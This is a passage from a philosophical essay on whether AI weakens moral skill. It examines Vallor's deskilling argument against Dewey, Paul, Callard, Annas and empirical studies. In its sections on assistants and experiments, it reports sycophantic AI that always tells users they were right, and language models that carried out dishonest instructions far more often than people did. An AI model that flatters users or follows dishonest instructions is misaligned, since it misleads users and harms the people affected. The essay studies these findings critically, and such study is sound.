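She can then point out that the selfish voter knows what to fear. Scientists identified the danger of climate change decades ago, and the main remedy is clear. In her 2016 book, Vallor argues that the effects of new technologies are much harder to foresee, which makes fixed rules and calculations of consequences less reliable guides. Nobody can vote against a harm that nobody has noticed or named, as Wood's case shows. Until then, people depend on the judgement of those who sense that something is wrong.

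This answer works better for chatbots than for climate change, which is much of the reason Vallor considers the problem urgent. It also supports a weaker premise than the one she often states. The weaker premise is that people need practical wisdom, which is as old as any virtue on her list, for situations that the record describes only in part.

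## Does moral learning need unfamiliar situations?

The premise that moral growth requires going beyond past patterns can apply to a society or to one person. A society's patterns are in the historical record, while a person's are her own habits, which she can go beyond without doing anything new to humanity. Raising a child, for example, is new to every first-time parent, though people have always done it. For individuals, then, the question is whether people become better only by meeting situations unfamiliar *to them*.

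### Why the unfamiliar might matter

Parenthood is Vallor's best example because, as she tells Gordon, it makes people exercise their virtues "in a totally new situation". Ten years of being patient with colleagues may hardly prepare a woman for a baby who has been screaming since two in the morning. But Vallor also says that parents improve with practice. The parent discovers what she lacks in the new situation, then acquires it through repeated similar nights.

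In her Edinburgh lecture, Vallor also argues that people need boredom, because empty mental space is "where values are chosen". She describes a bored child who took up her mother's guitar, climbed a big rock and opened her father's neglected Bible. The child later dropped some of these interests, but choosing them showed her that she could make things matter. Vallor fears that phones and AI now fill all the empty time when people could make such choices.

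Boredom, however, is a familiar situation, even to children. It gives a child time that nobody has planned for her, which she can use to learn the guitar or to bully her cousin. So the argument from boredom supports leaving people free to choose what to do, which is different from putting them in unfamiliar situations.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill calls for "experiments of living". He takes up Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that people need freedom and a variety of situations to develop. Mill gives three reasons for not simply following custom. First, the experience behind a custom may be too narrow, or people may have misread it. Second, a sound custom may not suit a particular person. Third, even a good and suitable custom teaches nothing to someone who follows it only because it is the custom, since people strengthen their moral powers, like their muscles, by using them. Mill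 also imagines machines that build houses, try legal cases and say prayers, and thinks replacing human beings with them would be a considerable loss.

Mill's third reason is the closest to Vallor's worry, but it is a reason to make choices, and people can choose to keep an old practice. A woman who considers whether to keep the Sabbath as her parents did, and decides to, has used her perception and judgement as fully as if she had decided to stop. Mill also thinks it absurd to live as if nobody had learned anything before we were born.

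The American philosopher John Dewey has a better argument for unfamiliar situations. His *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) compares life to a journey. The traveller walks without attending to the path until something stops him. After a moment of confusion, he looks around, remembers where he was going and makes a plan. Dewey writes of habit that "only a hitch in its workings occasions emotion and provokes thought."

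This describes the ready-made email rather well. Suppose a woman is replying to a colleague about his weak proposal. Her habit of being pleasant conflicts with her habit of telling the truth when she gets to "I enjoyed reading it". She might stop there if she were typing the sentence herself, but a ready-made draft lets her move past it before she feels the conflict.

But Dewey thinks people need habits to learn from obstacles. In *Human Nature and Conduct*, he explains that an adult learns more than a baby from the same scene because the adult has habits to draw on. Without any habits, a person would only be irritated and confused, though a person with nothing but habit would repeat the same actions like a machine. Dewey compares the effect of too much disturbance to shell shock.

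The philosopher L. A. Paul goes further, arguing that people can come to value some things only after a new kind of experience. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) argues that certain experiences, such as having a first child, teach us something no description could, and change what we care about as a result. If some moral concerns are like this, practice in familiar situations will not produce them.

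Paul's opening example, however, is becoming a vampire. The new vampire also knows something he couldn't have known before, has new concerns and assures his friends that they would love being vampires. Paul is writing about rational choice and doesn't claim that transformation makes people better. A recruit who learns to enjoy cruelty in a brutal army has also had a transformative experience, and he may be less likely than anyone else to see what is wrong with cruelty.

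Agnes Callard asks how people can work towards a value they don't yet grasp. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) starts from a dilemma. If a person's new value follows from values she already has, she has only worked out the implications of who she already was. If it doesn't, the change seems to be something that happened to her. Callard answers that a learner can be guided by the person she is trying to become, whom she understands imperfectly but better as she goes on. *Proleptic Reasons* uses the example of someone learning to appreciate classical music, who knows her appreciation is defective and keeps listening partly for that reason.

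Vallor's guitar came to matter because she chose it, whereas Callard's listener believes the music is already worth hearing and wants to learn to hear why. Callard's description fits moral learning better, because a man learning compassion should think that other people's pain mattered before he took an interest in it.

Callard also describes aspiration as work that involves repeated attempts to get something right. Parents and teachers can help, but they "assist, rather than substitute for" the learner's own activity. People can learn an unfamiliar value in familiar situations, as when someone learns to love a string quartet by hearing it thirty times.

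### Three premises that are too strong

These ideas suggest an argument that none of these philosophers makes in quite this form. It has three premises: people improve morally only by thinking and choosing, they think and choose only when habit fails them, and habit fails them only in unfamiliar situations. If all three were true, moral learning would need unfamiliar situations, but there are good objections to each.

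The first premise leaves out habituation. Suppose someone can admit a mistake only after a struggle, but by the fortieth time she does it without one. Her situation was familiar and she had no new thought, yet on Aristotle's view she has moved from continence to virtue. As Annas explains in *Virtue, Skill and Vice* (2015), the virtuous person differs from the continent one in having no contrary desire to overcome.

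Repetition also makes feedback easier to interpret. Suppose that relatives take bad news well 60% of the time when a nurse is blunt, and 80% of the time when she first asks what they already know (the figures are invented). If she tries each approach once, only the better one succeeds 32% of the time. They tie 56% of the time, and the worse one looks better 12% of the time. If she tries each approach fifty times, the better one comes out ahead about 98% of the time. But she can learn this only if the conversations are similar enough to compare, so someone who meets a hundred quite different situations once each doesn't have this advantage.

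Beginners also learn by copying. Annas points out that children start learning the virtues from parents, friends, books and films before they can learn critically. They copy conduct that has already happened, so in that sense every exemplar belongs to the past. Han (2023), in *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, reports that people respond more strongly to stories about exemplary conduct when the person seems relatable and the conduct attainable. On that evidence, a colleague who admits an error in a meeting may inspire more people than a saint in extraordinary circumstances.

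The second premise, that people think only when habit fails, leaves out the wish to get better, which Annas calls the drive to aspire. A learner with this drive tries to understand the point of what she was taught and to improve on it, even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, after a good lesson, a teacher may wonder why she never calls on one quiet boy.

As for the third premise, familiar situations can cause plenty of trouble. The habits that conflict in the email are both old. Or a friend may tell a man that the joke he has made every Christmas for twenty years has always hurt her, which gives him new information about a familiar situation.

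Randell (2023), in *Familiar transformative experiences*, offers some harder cases. A doctor who has worked for years in an emergency department, and often imagines what his patients are going through, becomes a patient there himself after an accident. Being a patient is new to him, but nothing about it surprises him, and he still comes away with a deeper understanding of patients. In another case, even the type of experience is familiar. A woman has been through several courses of therapy without success, and the next one changes her life, perhaps because she now has friends who encourage her. Randell concludes that whether an experience transforms people depends partly on the perspective they bring to it.

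One could object that therapy with supportive friends is a new kind of experience. Randell replies that if we define kinds of experience that narrowly, new kinds become easier to imagine in advance, and Paul's theory depends on their being hard to imagine. The cases are invented, so they can't show how often such changes occur. Still, many people have reread a novel at forty and found that they now side with the parents.

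### How practice and novelty fit together

Annas's comparison of virtue with practical skill explains why both sides are partly right. An apprentice builder starts by copying an expert, but he isn't supposed to go on copying. Once he understands why the expert builds as she does, he can deal with a site unlike any he has seen. Similarly, Annas says, someone who has learned a virtue will probably respond to a new situation with a type of action she wasn't taught, but she will still be exercising the same virtue.

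A boy might learn honesty by admitting that he has broken plates. Years later he is an accountant, and his manager asks him to put the wrong month on an invoice. If he learned only to confess to breakages, his training doesn't help him, but if he learned to care whether other people are deceived, he knows what is wrong with the request. Until something like this happened, his parents might not have been able to tell which he had learned.

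Routine also helps people deal with novelty. Adams (2015), in *Comments on Intelligent Virtue*, credits Annas with showing that a virtuous person needn't think through every step of an action afresh, which presumably leaves that person more attention for whatever is unusual. Likewise, in Vallor's mountain-climbing comparison, climbers gain skill through repeated practice, and that skill lets them climb the next mountain, which may be one nobody has seen before.

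Coping with new situations doesn't prove that someone is virtuous, though. Annas observes that a cruel person can understand other people as sensitively as a tactful one, and use that understanding to hurt them. A successful swindler also gets better at handling unfamiliar victims.

Moral learning requires unfamiliar situations only in a limited sense. Whatever a person now handles well was once new to her, and someone who had met only one kind of situation could hardly have practical wisdom, which involves seeing how situations differ. But adults can become more honest, patient or brave in situations they have faced many times. A more defensible claim is that unfamiliar situations help people who already have some relevant habits and can find out how well they acted. The best-supported claim is that unfamiliar situations test whether someone has learned a virtue or only a routine.

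### Classroom dilemmas and football teams

Moral educators have tried to produce growth by confronting students with hard cases. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral reasoning develops in stages, from avoiding punishment, through winning approval and respecting the law, to applying general principles. *The Effects of Classroom Moral Discussion upon Children's Level of Moral Judgment* (Blatt and Kohlberg, 1975) describes classes in which pupils argued about dilemmas while the teacher drew attention to reasoning one stage above their own. Nearly two thirds of the first small group, aged 11 and 12, moved up a full stage in twelve weeks. In a larger study in ordinary schools, the average gain was about a third of a stage.

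Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma (1985), in *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?*, combined 55 studies that used a questionnaire called the Defining Issues Test. Dilemma discussion programmes raised scores by 0.41 standard deviations on average, while programmes lasting three weeks or less raised them by 0.09.

The test measures how often people favour reasons based on general principles over those based on self-interest or existing rules. Han used a simplified version with 24 multiple-choice questions about three dilemmas, including whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug. The score is the percentage of answers that appeal to principles. Among 1,596 undergraduates, its standard deviation was 21.74 points. If the 1985 average applied to this version, a course of discussion would raise the score by about nine points, or two more principled answers out of 24.

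That is different from virtue. Han notes that moral reasoning alone doesn't reliably predict what people are motivated to do. He also gave the test to ChatGPT in 2023, and it scored 45.83, not far below the students' median of 50, but few people would conclude that it was almost as virtuous as a typical student.

The studies also didn't isolate the effect of novelty. They compared students who discussed dilemmas with students who didn't, and the successful programmes combined unfamiliar cases with many weeks of practice. Short programmes had poor results, which suggests that a brief encounter with an unfamiliar dilemma does little, though those programmes may have been worse in other ways too.

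Research on prejudice comes closer to real life because it involves meeting unfamiliar people. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies with more than 250,000 participants. People who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, but the average correlation was only about −0.21, which means differences in contact go with roughly 4% of the variation in prejudice. Most of the studies were surveys, so it is hard to tell whether contact makes people tolerant or tolerant people seek contact.

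Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated*, looked for studies that randomly assigned people to have contact with another group and measured the outcome at least a day later. They found only 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice, but the effects were considerably weaker for racial and ethnic prejudice, and no study tested whether contact reduces such prejudice in adults over 25.

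In *Building Social Cohesion between Christians and Muslims through Soccer in Post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) randomly assigned Christian amateur soccer players to all-Christian teams or to teams that included Muslims. Those with Muslim teammates were more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship award, and more likely to be training with Muslims six months later. But they were not much more likely to visit a restaurant in mostly Muslim Mosul or attend a mixed social event, and their attitudes to Muslims in general didn't change consistently.

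This experiment measured what people did, which makes it better evidence about character than a questionnaire. It also resembles Annas's test. The players had learned to treat Muslims well in football, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to other settings. They also spent a season playing with the same people, who didn't remain strangers, so growing familiarity may have been part of what helped.

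### Whether reading about it is enough

If people benefit from unfamiliar situations, it matters whether they have to live through them. Paul thinks they do if they are to learn what an experience is like. She compares describing parenthood to describing the colour of the sky to someone who has never seen colour. Randell reports a reply by the philosopher Yuri Cath, who points out that memory, like imagination, is imperfect. A mother's memory of her first baby is only a rough guide to life with her second, but we still say that she knows what having a baby is like. If a rough model based on memory can count as knowledge, one based on imagination may too.

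The quality of the model matters more than this reply implies. Psychologists reported that students who briefly imagined a pleasant conversation with a Muslim stranger became much more willing to meet Muslims, by 0.86 standard deviations. When Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated the study with more than 6,000 people for *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the effect was 0.13. People who imagine a conversation for a minute draw only on what they already believe about strangers, so it is not surprising that they learned little from it.

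Reading and argument can change behavior. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) assigned 1,332 university students to study the ethics of either eating meat or charitable giving. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and had one 50-minute discussion. The researchers then examined campus restaurant receipts for 495 of them. The share of meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other group.

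Buying one fairly cheap lunch is a minor act, and the researchers couldn't tell which part of the teaching had caused the change. But the result challenges the view that moral learning must begin with an unfamiliar situation, because the students saw their usual lunch differently after a class.

Reading can't supply the practice that habituation requires. Aristotle thought that people become brave by doing brave things, and a multiple-choice question doesn't frighten anyone enough to count as practice. A role-play comes closer because the other person responds. It also lets beginners make mistakes without hurting anyone, which is a reason to use it before they face the real situation. Described or simulated situations can therefore change what people notice and think, and give them some rehearsal, but people still have to act when something is at stake.

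### A nurse, a new parent and an agreeable assistant

An AI system's training data come from humanity's past, but what counts as unfamiliar to a user depends on her own past. The premise that AI mirrors only extend old patterns therefore can't settle whether they deprive individuals of moral novelty. A model trained on nothing written after 1900 could still give a twenty-year-old the first good argument she had heard against one of her opinions. Using the same model only to polish what she already thought could also keep her from encountering such arguments.

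Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a program that answers relatives' routine questions and passes on only the cases it can't classify. A newly qualified nurse now meets more unfamiliar situations per shift than her predecessors did, but this is poor moral training because the program takes away the familiar cases she needs to learn from. When a son insists that nobody tell his mother her diagnosis, the nurse has to respond without having had the two hundred ordinary conversations with worried sons that would have taught her what they are usually afraid of. Dewey would expect her to be confused, and he would probably be right. An experienced nurse might do well with the same program, at least until her own skills faded from disuse.

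Suppose a five-year-old asks his father at bedtime whether Grandma is going to die. While the boy brushes his teeth, the father asks a chatbot what to say. It suggests using plain words and avoiding "going to sleep", which can make a child afraid of bedtime. The advice is old, but the father hasn't heard it before. He still has to talk to his son, who may ask who will feed Grandma's cat. The father has no prepared answer to that, so he is still in the totally new situation that Vallor describes, only somewhat better prepared. The father would lose the chance to learn if he handed the boy the phone to ask the chatbot himself.

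The third user has just moved to a new city, with a new job and three flatmates he didn't choose, so he faces plenty of unfamiliar situations. Every evening he describes the day's quarrels to an assistant that always tells him he was being perfectly reasonable. His flatmates provide the hitches that Dewey thought necessary, but the assistant removes each one before the user has looked into it. In the nurse's arithmetic, this is like recording every conversation as a success. Bluntness and tact would both score 100%, so fifty attempts at each would teach him no more than one.

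He could stop asking the assistant, or ask the flatmates instead. But his trouble arises because the developers trained the assistant to please its user, not because the training data are old. The data surely include many complaints by people who have lived with men like him, and the assistant leaves them out.

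## Does handing judgement to AI weaken moral skill?

Vallor worries about users like a man who takes his flatmates' quarrels to an AI assistant every evening. Her third premise is that people increasingly let AI judge and choose for them, and part of her fourth is that they get less practice as a result. Surveys and experiments can test both claims.

### How much people hand over

Personal advice is a small share of what people ask AI for, but the total is large. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used a program to sort ChatGPT messages by topic, and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection. By July 2025 about 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week, which implies about 340 million a week on these subjects, or roughly one per user every two weeks. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026),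 12% of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

Another 8% of the ChatGPT messages were requests for help with personal writing or communication, four times as many as were about relationships. Vallor's email example is a request of this kind. A woman who asks a chatbot for a polite way to decline her brother's invitation may not notice a moral question, as she would if she asked whether to forgive him, though the message also affects how she treats him. If Vallor is right, people probably lose most of their practice through requests that don't look moral. However, in about two thirds of all writing requests, users supplied text for ChatGPT to work on, so many of these people had at least made an attempt.

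Counting requests doesn't show who makes the decision. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a program to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might displace the user's own judgement. About one conversation in 2,100 had a severe potential to distort the user's value judgements, as when someone asks whether a partner is manipulative and accepts the assistant's answer. At that rate, an assistant that held 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases daily. Milder cases were much more common.

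People can also underestimate how much AI advice influences them. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked 767 Americans whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, after each had read a ChatGPT answer arguing for or against. They tended to agree with whichever answer they had read, yet 80% said they would have made the same judgement without it. The effect is presumably weaker when the dilemma involves family rather than imaginary strangers.

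A great many people consult AI about how to treat each other, and the number has grown with AI use in general. There is less evidence that they let AI decide, and Vallor's third premise depends on them doing both.

### From machine tools to moral skill

Vallor's 2015 paper on moral deskilling starts from a debate about factories. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that employers use machinery to separate planning from doing. A machinist in an older workshop read the drawing, chose the order of the cuts and judged the speed partly by sound and feel. With automated machine tools, a programmer in an office made those choices, and the machinist loaded the metal and watched. The factory could then pay him less and replace him more easily.

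In *The Future of Military Virtue*, an earlier version of her argument, Vallor (2013) adds that losing a skill matters for reasons other than wages. Even if machines made excellent furniture for everyone, it would be a pity if no human could build a chair. She thinks moral skills are valuable in the same way, but far more so.

The rest of the argument starts from the claim that practical wisdom requires moral skills, such as knowing how to break bad news or when to hold back from using force. These skills alone don't make someone virtuous, because a skilled person may not bother to use them, or may act well only for show. But a person without them will often fail despite the best intentions. People acquire moral skills through particular practices, given enough repetition and the right conditions, including useful feedback. Technology can transform those practices or make them unnecessary.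 Unless something replaces them, people will then have fewer moral skills and less chance of becoming virtuous.

Vallor acknowledges that the conclusion is conditional. She calls deskilling "an empirical question" that depends on how people use a particular technology. She also admits Braverman's thesis went out of fashion largely because computers often gave office workers more demanding work than filing and copying. People have raised false alarms about moral skills before. In the 1920s, some feared that the telephone would leave everyone isolated and unable to deal with each other.

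Automated weapons are the most developed of Vallor's three cases. Armed forces often promise to keep a human "on the loop" who can veto a machine's decision to fire. By 2013 some systems already gave that person only a fraction of a second, and Vallor expected operators to supervise dozens or hundreds of machines at once. She asks how anyone would become fit to hold the veto, since a good supervisor needs to have made many such decisions and learned from the mistakes, and in a fully automated army nobody makes them any more. Vallor grants for the sake of argument that robots might make fewer errors than frightened or vengeful soldiers, but that would not resolve her question about the supervisors. She doubts that war games and simulators could train them, because simulations lack the moral gravity of real combat.

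Hovd, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks this treats military virtue too much as a trait of the individual soldier. He argues that a soldier's virtues depend partly on roles, rules and equipment, so deskilling is more likely to come from changes in the institution than from changes in anyone's psychology. Vallor partly agrees, noting that an army can also discourage moral reasoning without computers, by using legalistic templates and decision trees.

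Vallor's example from new media is multitasking. She argues that knowing when to give something one's full attention is critical to a virtuous character. A man who answers messages while his sister describes her divorce may say all the right things and still miss that she is frightened about money. He still makes his own decisions, but he has become worse at noticing what he should be deciding about.

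The remaining case is robots that care for the sick and the old. Good care takes conversation, touch and empathy, and carers learn these by looking after people. Wong (2019) explains in *Rituals and Machines* that Vallor favours robots that relieve carers of particular exhausting tasks. A robot that lifts a patient out of bed spares the nurse's back and lets her talk to him, but if it also keeps him company at night, she loses the conversation.

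How worrying these cases are depends on how well a moral skill carries over from one activity to another. If it carries over easily, a nurse who no longer sits up with patients can still practise patience with her own children. If it doesn't, she loses skill only at a task the robot now does, which matters mainly when the robot fails or needs supervision. The experiment with Iraqi footballers, who treated Muslims better in football than elsewhere, suggests that much of what people learn in one activity doesn't carry over. In that case, weapons are dangerous because somebody has to supervise them. A general-purpose assistant could be a problem whether or not skills carry over, since the same program can help with the patient, the children and the sister's divorce, leaving its user nowhere to practise unaided.

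### Answers without the climb

In *The AI Mirror*, Vallor describes the loss more broadly, using Sellars's idea of a space of reasons. In a passage that Graeff quotes, she warns that a machine-learning model can reach a solution while bypassing this space. When people accept its answer to a moral or political question, they skip the reasoning, and the answer may look neutral to them.

In her Edinburgh lecture, Vallor complains that companies mostly design AI tools to fill the space of reasons with answers. She gives the example of someone who asks how to repair a damaged friendship and gets a confident reply almost at once. She says a language model is unlikely to answer "I'm not sure" or "why don't you tell me?" unless its user has told it to. A friend might well ask, "What did you actually say to her?", and having to answer may make the person realise what they have been leaving out.

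Getting an answer doesn't have to end a person's thinking, though. A father who looks up how to talk to his son about Grandma's death still has to deal with his son's next question, and readers of advice columns often enjoy disagreeing with the advice. Whether people keep thinking depends on what they wanted from the answer, and someone who wanted permission will probably stop once they have it.

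Vallor's image of the catapult and the mountain has changed. In 2021, *The Thoughts The Civilized Keep* compared the early language model GPT-3 to someone catapulted onto the side of Everest. Vallor was describing the machine, which treated each task as a separate leap and built up no understanding from one to the next. Her 2024 lecture adds a person who rides to the summit on the robot's back without learning to climb. The later version supports her argument better, because the passenger misses the practice even if the robot climbs every step.

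The argument also assumes that the effort matters more than the result. This is true of a student's essay, since nobody needs the essay itself. It is less obvious when someone is trying to repair a damaged friendship, because the friend needs an apology and a good one is better than a clumsy one. Vallor could answer that the friend also wants some sign that the apology took effort. Most people would probably agree, unless the unaided apology made things worse.

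### The bootstrapping problem

Chapter 6 of *The AI Mirror* is about what Vallor calls the bootstrapping problem. People need virtues such as humility, care and courage to decide which AI systems to build and when to do without them. But if they use AI badly, they miss the practice they need to develop those virtues. Lee reads Vallor as treating judgement and moral imagination both as preconditions of responsible design and as correctives to it, but this assumes that society already has them.

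In the chapter, Vallor traces some of the difficulty to Plato's mistake of keeping craftsmen out of political deliberation, which split technical excellence from ethical wisdom (van Bussel, 2025, *AI as a Mirror*). She wants engineers to have both. But the reviewer for *Comment* complains that she gives little guidance on how people can develop the virtues they need to use these tools well.

The problem is not truly circular. People still learn honesty from parents, friends and colleagues without first having to use AI well, and a moderately sensible person can use AI moderately well without already having the virtues. Likewise, Aristotle's beginners can do just acts at someone else's suggestion before they are just.

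A difference of degree can still trap people in a decline. Suppose, using invented figures, that moral skill is scored from 0 to 100, and that a person's score is also the percentage of hard decisions he thinks through himself, leaving the rest to AI. Practice adds 10 points a year if he thinks through every decision, and proportionally less if he thinks through fewer. Forgetting always takes away 4 points a year, so practice and forgetting balance at a score of 40. Someone who starts at 60 gains 6 points and loses 4 in the first year. Someone who starts at 30 gains 3 and loses 4, so he hands over more decisions and then gets worse faster.

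Suppose the parents of the person who starts at 30 make him think through 60% of his decisions. He gains 2 points a year, reaches 42 after six years, and keeps improving after they drop the rule. The model is based on the assumption that AI use displaces practice, which Vallor has to show. If it does, people can still recover with help from others, who don't have to be morally exceptional themselves.

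Children need this help most. Ess (2025), an emeritus professor of ethics at the University of Oslo, distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill they had, from "no-skilling", in which they never get the chance to acquire it. Most adults who began using chatbots in their forties had already been apologising without help for decades. A child has had almost no practice and depends on adults to insist on it, so the trap would become serious if parents and teachers had fallen into it too. Story's hope that people will get used to AI, as they did to photographs, is less reassuring here. People could check a photograph against what they had seen, but someone who has never apologised without help has no apology of their own to compare with the AI's.

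Van Bussel argues that even conscientious engineers have little power inside companies that put shareholders first, so training them in virtue may change very little about what the companies sell. He suggests that antitrust action and worker ownership might work better. Neither requires anyone to become virtuous first, so if he is right, they offer another way out of the circle.

### Upskilling, freed time and ritual

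Vallor has always accepted that technology could build moral skills. She suggests that AI could draw soldiers' attention to morally important features of a battlefield, or give them feedback on how well their decision-making habits fit the norms of honour and restraint. Soldiers would still make the decisions, and they might learn more from each one. But she worries that armies are unlikely to ask for such systems unless their leaders already care about moral skill.

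Another reply is that AI frees people for harder judgements. The mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking. Vallor partly agrees. She remembers the panic over pocket calculators in schools and defends their use, because handing off simple mental work often lets people take on more sophisticated work.

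Suppose a head teacher lets AI write forty routine letters and spends the afternoon with the family of a boy who has stopped coming to school. This is plainly a good exchange if she has twenty years' experience, although she might use the afternoon for forty more letters instead. A trainee may need to write the routine letters to learn what parents worry about, just as the newly qualified nurse needed ordinary conversations before she could handle difficult ones. The comparison with calculators is also limited, because nobody minds whether the sender of an invoice did the sum herself, but people often care who wrote an apology.

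In his reply to Vallor, Pak-Hang Wong accepts that moral deskilling is a real danger but finds her account of how people acquire virtue underdeveloped. If people became virtuous simply by trying to do their jobs well, a carer would have no reason to keep practising once a robot did the job better. If they became virtuous by deliberately training a skill, avoiding deskilling would be a matter of choosing the right tools, and Wong thinks this blames individuals and designers for things they only partly control.

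Wong turns instead to the Confucian idea of *li*, usually translated as ritual, which covers everyday manners and posture as well as ceremonies. *Li* tells people in a given relationship how to act and what attitude to show. For example, a son should care for his elderly mother himself, in particular ways that express respect. Performing the ritual also trains the feelings that go with it. The ancient philosopher Xunzi wrote that ritual "cuts off what is too long and extends what is too short", which Wong takes to mean that it tames excessive desires and strengthens ethical feelings.

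On this view, a community should look at its rituals of care before deciding what a care robot may do. The robot can lift the mother, but it shouldn't take over her son's part in the ritual. Wong would also build manners into machines, and mentions a design for a mobile phone that shouts back at users who talk too loudly in public.

Ritual gives people a reason to keep doing something that a machine does better. The words of a condolence note, for example, are mostly borrowed, and few people mind that "I'm so sorry for your loss" is unoriginal. If an office expects its staff to write such notes by hand, each of them has to spend a few minutes thinking about the bereaved colleague, even if they copy the wording from a chatbot.

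Wong admits that he can't fully answer the objection that rituals are conservative and technology may change life too quickly for them to keep up. But he points out that people have revised rituals before, and that a change radical enough to break them would threaten other moral standards too. Another problem is that ritual preserves whatever the community already practises. Where custom leaves the care of elderly parents entirely to daughters, ritual will maintain the daughters' skill at caring without helping sons develop it.

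### What the experiments measured

Losing a technical skill, behaving worse while using AI, and losing moral skill in a lasting way are three separate effects, and the evidence for each is very different. Discussions of AI and deskilling often treat them as one.

The best-known evidence on technical skill comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot suspicious growths. After the AI was introduced, the doctors used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

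A fall of that size could lead to deaths, but deskilling may not explain all of it. The researchers didn't assign patients at random to the earlier or later period, and the centres were much busier in the later one, with 1,382 examinations in total. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier period. Something else had probably changed as well, such as the mix of patients or how tired the doctors were.

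A randomised trial gives firmer evidence about skills people haven't yet learned. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers use a software library that was new to them. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% in a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, which is no-skilling on a very small scale. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than people who had it write the code, but they chose these approaches themselves, so the approach may not have caused the difference.

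These results don't show that moral skill will weaken too. The Australian National University's *Project Description* for research on "moral automation" treats this as an open question. Endoscopists practise spotting adenomas only at work, but people practise patience and tact almost everywhere.

There is stronger evidence that people behave worse *while* they use AI. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, people saw the roll of a die and earned more for reporting a higher number. About 95% were honest when they reported the number themselves. Among those who had to instruct a machine to report for them, about 75% were honest when they wrote explicit rules, such as what to report after rolling a two. Honesty fell to between 12% and 16% when they only set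 a goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

Someone who moves a slider towards profit can avoid facing the lie that they would have to spell out in a rule such as "if the die shows two, report six". Vallor's sender, who approves "I enjoyed reading it" without having to come up with the words, is in much the same position. The researchers also gave written instructions to language models and to people, and the models carried out fully dishonest ones far more often. When a human assistant refuses to cheat, the employer has a reason to reconsider, and that reason is missing when a program obeys.

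The participants hadn't become worse people, however. Each group was new to its task, and the groups differed in honesty because they had to give their instructions in different ways. Someone who lied with the slider one day might have reported honestly the next.

Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Compared with those who got a version that didn't flatter them, those who got a flattering version were about 25% more convinced that they had been right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering version more highly and were more willing to use it again. The paper *Science*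 published in March 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 participants and reaches the same conclusion.

Both groups in the conflict experiment used AI, so the result concerns the effect of flattery and doesn't show whether a tactless friend would have helped more or less than either chatbot. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions straight after one conversation, and some participants may have changed their minds and apologised later.

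None of these studies shows a lasting loss of moral skill, because none tested how well people handled a moral situation alone after relying on AI for a long time. Such a loss is plausible. If Aristotle is right about habituation, someone who lets a program cheat for him every week is shaping his character, and so is someone who is told every evening that his flatmates are to blame. But the experiments didn't test the part of Vallor's fourth premise that links single lapses to a worse character.

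Researchers could test whether handing judgement to AI weakens moral skill by randomly assigning half of a group of newly promoted managers to use AI for difficult messages and conversations for a year, and asking the rest to do without. Every manager would then give bad news to an employee without help, and raters who didn't know which group each manager was in would judge how well they did it. If AI had lowered their skill by a fifth of a standard deviation, about the size of many effects in education, the study would need about 390 managers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. To see whether the loss lasted, the researchers would have to take the AI away and test everyone again some months later.

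## Does AI use narrow what a society thinks and values?

Even if every manager in such an experiment kept her skill, they might all come to give bad news in much the same way. The collective half of Vallor's fourth premise is that reliance on AI narrows a group's values. This claim needs its own evidence because people can lose skill without becoming more alike, or the reverse.

The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which developers train models on what people write, people take advice and wording from the models, and the next models learn from what those people then write. Someone who leaves "I enjoyed reading it" in an AI-drafted email adds an example for next year's model to learn from, perhaps without deciding to.

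### Counting the same evidence twice

The loop can also make people too confident. Suppose a manager has seen ten cases that seem to show that employees prefer to get bad news by email. She says so in conversations with a chatbot, and the developers train a later version on what she and others like her said. When she asks that version for advice, it answers that employees prefer email. She takes this as a second opinion and feels as sure as if she had seen twenty cases, but she is counting the same ten twice. The developers make a similar mistake if they treat what she says next as new evidence of what people think.

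In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, who also led the work on ProgressGym, He and colleagues (2025) turn this into a mathematical model. *N* agents, one of them the AI, try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, every person measures the number with some random error, then reports an estimate and her confidence in it. The AI combines the reports and announces the result, which each person combines with her own measurements. People don't talk to one another. The AI trusts each person to degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to degree λ₂. Trust of 0.1 means giving a report a tenth of the weight its stated confidence would justify.

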